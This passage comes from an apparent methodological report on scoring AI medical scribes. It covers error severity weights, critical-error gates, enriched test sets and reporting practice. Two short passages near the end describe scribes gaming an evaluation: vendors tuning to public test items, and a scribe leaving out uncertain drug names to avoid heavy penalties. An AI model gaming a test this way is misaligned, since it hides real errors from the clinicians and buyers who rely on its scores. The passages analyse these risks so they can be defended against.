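The result depends on those percentages, which are invented. At weights of 1:8:24, B wins only if severe errors are more than 2.3 times as likely as minor ones to go unnoticed. The closest real figures show the opposite pattern. In Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes, doctors left in 21 of the 41 clinically significant errors that reached them (51%) and 307 of the 420 others (73%). Using 73% for minor errors and 51% for the rest, A would win, with an expected harm of about 497 against B's 752.

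Doctors may have noticed many of those harmless errors and not bothered to fix them. Some of the significant errors were also easy to spot. An evaluator should therefore estimate u separately for low-salience and high-salience errors within each grade, which requires an experiment with planted errors.

### Weights already in use

The ratio 1:8:24 comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models' medical advice on 100 cases adapted from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1, or failing to recommend one rated 9, counted as potentially severe harm. If the three physicians did not all agree on "severe", the grade dropped by one level.

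To choose the weights, Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and looked for a region where small changes barely affected the ranking of the models. They then took the lowest weights whose ranking had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the rankings from neighbouring weights. They therefore chose 24 because it gave a stable ranking, not because of evidence that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. It is useful to know that slightly different weights would give much the same ranking, but a stable ranking can still put the more dangerous system first.

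The benchmark's scoring would also need to change before anyone used it to evaluate AI scribes. A model that recommended the right drug at a different dose earned half credit. That may be fair for advice that a doctor will adapt, but a note that records 100 units of insulin instead of 10 deserves no credit.

Few evaluations of clinical summaries weight errors. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of such research, found that only six studies (20%) analysed failures and only one examined risks to patient safety. Biro and colleagues gave no weights to the errors they counted, so the similar totals for their two scribes don't show that the products were equally safe.

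Draper and colleagues did weight errors by harm. They averaged their four doctors' severity ratings for each error, then calculated an "Impact Score" in two ways. The linear version uses the average rating, w, as it stands. The exponential version is eʷ − e, where e is about 2.718:

| Severity rating | Linear score | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not relevant) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (negligible) | 2 | 4.67 |
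| 3 (somewhat relevant) | 3 | 17.4 |
| 4 (very relevant) | 4 | 51.9 |
| 5 (fatal) | 5 | 146 |

On the linear scale, five irrelevant errors are as bad as one fatal error, which is hard to defend. The exponential scale fixes that, but averaging the doctors' ratings before converting them to scores weakens the fix. If two doctors rate an error 5 and the other two rate it 3, the average is 4 and the score is 51.9. Scoring each rating separately and then averaging would give 81.5. A hospital that wants to flag potentially fatal errors should prefer the second method.

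Neither version accounts for the chance that a clinician will catch the error. Draper and colleagues also point out that the method takes a lot of doctors' time and that nobody has validated a score below which a scribe is safe enough. The Impact Score correlated only weakly with a general rating of note quality, so a well-written note could still contain harmful errors.

### Severity weights in translation

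People who evaluate translations have used severity weights for much longer. Many use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark each error and record its type and severity. Al Sharou and Specia (2022) give examples of errors that would be just as serious in a medical record, such as a wrong appointment time or a wrong number in a contract.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark errors in this way. A minor error carried a penalty of 1 point, a major error 5, and a sentence too garbled to analyse 25. Minor punctuation errors carried only 0.1. The researchers left out the "critical" grade that many versions of MQM include because they expected annotators to disagree about which errors were major and which were critical.

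The new scores changed the rankings. One human translation from English to German, which had come last of ten in an earlier evaluation, rose to third, behind two other human translations. The weights explain little of this change, because professional translators who gave each sentence a single overall score, without marking errors, also ranked the same three translations highest.

Other evaluators kept the critical grade but disagree about its weight. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives MQM's suggested weights as 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors. *LQM* (2026) uses 1, 5 and 25 and attributes them to the original MQM. *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, sets penalties of 50 points for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical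 one, which makes the text unfit for use. The ratio is 1:3:30.

Applied to the two invented scribes, the four scales give these scores:

| Source of the weights | Weights | A and B, if no errors are caught | A and B, with 20%, 50% and 80% unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1:8:24 | 800 and 1,084 | 352 and 279 |
| *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* | 1:5:10 | 600 and 1,010 | 210 and 238 |
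| *LQM* | 1:5:25 | 750 and 1,025 | 330 and 250 |
| European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation | 1:3:30 | 760 and 990 | 350 and 234 |

If no errors are caught, A has lower expected harm on every scale, because every severe weight is below 56. With the invented probabilities that errors go unnoticed, B has lower expected harm on every scale except 1:5:10. For the three larger severe weights, the ranking therefore depends on the assumption about unnoticed errors, not on which weight is used.

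Weighting errors by severity doesn't stop longer texts from diluting them, a problem that also affects word error rate. *LQM* divides the sum of the error weights by the number of words, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. A 1,000-word text with one critical error therefore still scores 97.5 out of 100. Scoring per note instead of per word avoids rewarding a scribe for writing longer notes.

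### Gates for severe errors

With a critical-error gate, a buyer doesn't have to decide how many minor errors equal one severe error. The buyer might reject any scribe that makes more than two severe errors per 1,000 notes. If the rates for the two invented scribes are accurate, A fails and B passes, even though A makes 500 fewer minor errors. Ontario's tender had no such limit on inaccurate notes, so a vendor whose scribe recorded the wrong drugs could make up for it with points for local presence.

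Translation researchers have used a similar rule for single sentences. Annotators following Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* sorted critical errors into categories, but the software only had to detect whether a sentence contained any of them. Wu and colleagues likewise report the share of cases in which a model's advice could have caused severe harm separately from their weighted score. That share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%.

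A gate can pass a scribe with 1.9 severe errors per 1,000 notes and fail one with 2.1, though the difference is trivial. It can also pass a scribe with thousands of minor errors that take clinicians hours to correct. A sensible buyer would apply the gate first and then use a weighted score to choose among the scribes that pass.

Proving that a scribe meets the limit is harder. By the rule of three, 1,500 notes without a severe error would put the upper limit on its severe error rate at two per 1,000 notes. A would almost certainly fail this test, since it would be expected to make 15 severe errors. B would also have a 78% chance of making at least one severe error and failing, even though its rate is one per 1,000 notes.

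Allowing a few errors makes the test fairer but much larger. To reject a scribe with a true rate of two severe errors per 1,000 notes in 95% of tests, and pass one with half that rate in about 80%, an evaluator would need roughly 9,700 notes and allow up to 12 severe errors. A small test can therefore identify a bad scribe but doesn't check enough notes to certify a good one.

### Test sets with extra hard cases

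An evaluator can find more of a scribe's severe errors in fewer notes by writing test consultations that give it more chances to make them. An enriched test set would include similar drug names, high-alert medications such as insulin and opioids, doses that are easy to misread by a factor of ten, and negations such as "no chest pain". Both names in a confusable pair need testing, because a speech recogniser may mistake one for the other more often than the reverse.

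*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test in which a scribe using video as well as sound documented simulated medication histories. The scribe got 98% of 2,160 details right. Its 46 errors included eight wrong drug names, eight wrong strengths or forms, and a prawn allergy recorded as "nil known". Three of the eight wrong names involved the same drug, lercanidipine, so a clinic's real error rate would depend heavily on how often its doctors prescribe that drug.

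To convert results from an enriched test into a real-world rate, the evaluator keeps the error rate for each kind of item separate and multiplies it by how often that item occurs in ordinary notes:

Errors per 1,000 notes = Σ (items per 1,000 ordinary notes × error rate in the test)

The frequencies can come from a clinic's prescribing records and a sample of its consultations. In this invented test, a scribe handles 500 items of each kind:

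| Item | Errors in the test | Error rate | Items per 1,000 ordinary notes | Expected errors per 1,000 ordinary notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily confused drug names | 10 | 2.0% | 50 | 1.0 |
| Other drug names | 1 | 0.2% | 950 | 1.9 |
| Doses of high-alert drugs | 5 | 1.0% | 40 | 0.4 |
| Denials of warning signs | 2 | 0.4% | 500 | 2.0 |
| Total | 18 | 0.9% | 1,540 | 5.3 |

Easily confused names cause more than half of the errors in the test but less than a fifth of those expected in ordinary notes. The estimate for other drug names is based on a single error, and its 95% confidence interval, about 0.05 to 10.5 errors per 1,000 notes, is wider than all the other uncertainty in the table combined. An enriched test therefore measures performance on difficult items well, but the evaluator also needs a large sample of ordinary ones.

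The conversion assumes that a drug name is as hard to transcribe in a scripted consultation as in a real one, but scripts may be easier. In the census by Fox and colleagues, notes from scenarios with deliberate traps contained errors less than half as often as notes from recorded mock consultations. The share of notes with an error was lowest, at 13.5%, for scenarios by a writer who didn't know about the traps. Adding traps to a script doesn't reproduce the interruptions, mumbling and changes of mind in real speech.

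Planted errors can also be unrealistic. When Fox and colleagues built their test of LLM judges, they tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note. Only 71 of the edited notes passed their checks. Most of the rest failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the text no longer read naturally. Nearly a third of the facts they mapped appeared more than once in the original notes. A test that used only complete omissions would leave out a common and difficult case, in which an allergy is missing from the allergy list but mentioned further down.

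The evaluator also needs to know what each note should have contained, and a clinician's own note is a poor guide. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The British notes averaged 10.7. For a test of the whole scribe, the script or the recording is a better standard than a transcript, which may already contain the recogniser's mistakes.

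An enriched test can't give a realistic value for u, because readers who keep finding errors are likely to become more alert than a doctor who sees a wrong drug once in several weeks.

### Objections to weighting

Nobody can measure how many misdated symptoms are as bad as one wrong drug, so every weight is partly a value judgement. The disagreement among translation evaluators shows how widely these judgements can differ. Counting all errors equally also applies weights, of 1:1:1, which few clinicians would defend. A buyer rarely needs exact weights. To choose between the invented scribes, it only has to decide whether a severe error is worse than 56 minor ones, or 14 after allowing for errors that clinicians catch. If one scribe made fewer errors of every grade and clinicians caught them equally often, it would score better with any positive weights.

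Choosing weights to keep rankings stable is harder to justify. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5, which best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. Severe errors are rare in tests of scribes, so weighting them heavily makes scores vary more between samples. Choosing weights for stability could therefore mean giving a low weight to the errors that matter most. Clinicians and patients should set the weights first, and the evaluator can then work out how many notes the test needs.

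Even with fixed weights, rankings can be unstable. At 1:8:24, with the invented chances of errors going unnoticed, B's true score is better than A's by 73 points, and a single severe error changes a score by 19. If errors are independent, A would still come out ahead in about one in seven tests of 1,000 notes. The translation paper that compared four sets of weights measures stability by rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and reports values between 0.05 and 0.27. It recommends 1:5:10 because that set had the highest value, but 0.27 is still low. Evaluators should publish a margin of error with every score and treat scribes as tied when their order could easily reverse.

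Many tests have too few severe errors to score. Draper and colleagues had only 56 notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 emergency visits and concluded that individual errors had low potential for harm on average. An average can be low even when some errors are dangerous. System A's errors have an average weight of 1.9, close to that of a minor error, though ten of the 430 are severe.

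Weighting can't make up for a small sample, but an evaluator can avoid treating a count of zero as proof of safety. If a scribe made no severe errors in 1,000 notes, the upper limit would be about three, and at a weight of 24 those errors would add as many as 72 points to its score before any allowance for clinicians' checks. Publishing the score with and without those points would show how much of it depends on errors that the test may have been too small to catch.

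Vendors could also train their scribes on the test. A public list of confusable drug names makes this easy, since a vendor could tune its recogniser to those names without improving on others. Wu and colleagues kept 70% of their cases private. To check whether they could detect cheating, they gave one model the public cases and answers to consult and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the models in the main comparison showed that pattern. A buyer could test scribes the same way by recording new consultations for each round, with drug names that no earlier round included.

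Private test cases don't stop a vendor from exploiting the scoring rules. If a wrong drug loses 24 points and a missing drug loses 1, a scribe could improve its score by leaving out every drug name it was unsure of. Omissions therefore need the same consequence grades as other errors. A visible gap, such as "drug name unclear", is different because it prompts the doctor to fill it in.

A fair score would also include the harm from false alarms in such prompts, since a vendor that faces heavy penalties for severe errors has a reason to flag anything doubtful. Suppose a new feature lets doctors correct eight of A's ten severe errors but adds 200 false alarms per 1,000 notes. If 80% of those eight errors would otherwise have gone unnoticed, the feature reduces expected harm by 8 × 0.8 × 24 ≈ 154 points. It is worth having only if a false alarm does less than 0.77 times as much harm as a minor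 error.

Even that sum may be too generous, because doctors who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones, which would raise u. One remedy is to drop the least important alerts. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), language models look for translation errors and grade them from 1 to 4. False alarms about inconsistent terms cluster at grade 1, so the system discards grade 1 errors of this type and keeps those with higher grades. A scribe could similarly query doubtful drug names and doses but leave doubtful dates alone.

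### What an evaluator should publish

A weighted score is useful only if readers can break it down into its components. For example, Jiang and colleagues published the average score out of 5 and the share of unsafe notes, meaning those that scored 1 or 2, for each level of noise in their stress test. With the mildest background speech, 66.9% of notes were unsafe and the average score was 3.92. Those figures can't both be right under the stated definition. If 66.9% of notes scored 2 or less, the average could be no higher than 2.99, even if every other note scored 5. The figures for recordings without added noise are also inconsistent.

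The error could be in the averages, the unsafe rates or the definition. Until someone recalculates the averages and rates from the individual scores, the finding that mild noise nearly doubled the number of unsafe notes is less certain than it appears. A table showing how many notes received each score would have let readers check this themselves.

For the two invented scribes, a useful summary would look like this:

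| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Minor, moderate and severe errors | 400, 20 and 10 | 900, 20 and 1 |
| 95% confidence interval for severe errors per 1,000 notes | 4.8 to 18.4 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| Score at 1:8:24, if no errors are caught | 800 | 1,084 |
| Score at 1:8:24, with 20%, 50% and 80% unnoticed | 352 | 279 |
| Gate of two severe errors per 1,000 notes | Fails | Not yet proven |

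The weight for severe errors at which the ranking changes, 56 or 14, would go below it, along with the source of the assumed chances that errors go unnoticed. B made only one severe error, but 1,000 notes are too few to show that its true rate is below the limit.

The evaluator should also list every severe error, with what the speaker said and what the note recorded. A reader who disagrees with a grade can then change it and recalculate the score. The list would also expose duplicates, like those in the census by Fox and colleagues, that would otherwise add the same error's weight to the score several times.

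Readers need to know who graded the errors and under what instructions, because one reviewer can find errors in almost every note that a more lenient reviewer passes as clean. They also need the product's version and the dates of the test. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of their three scribes, and about a fifth of their notes were six weeks older than the rest. A vendor may have changed the language model since then.

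Finally, the table should have a column for notes that clinicians wrote without a scribe. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) argues that safety research should compare scribes with other ways of taking notes, since tired and overloaded doctors make mistakes too. Wu and colleagues included a similar comparison in their benchmark by scoring the option of doing nothing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they evaluated. The equivalent for a scribe is to have the doctor write up the same consultation, and the same people grade both notes with the same weights.
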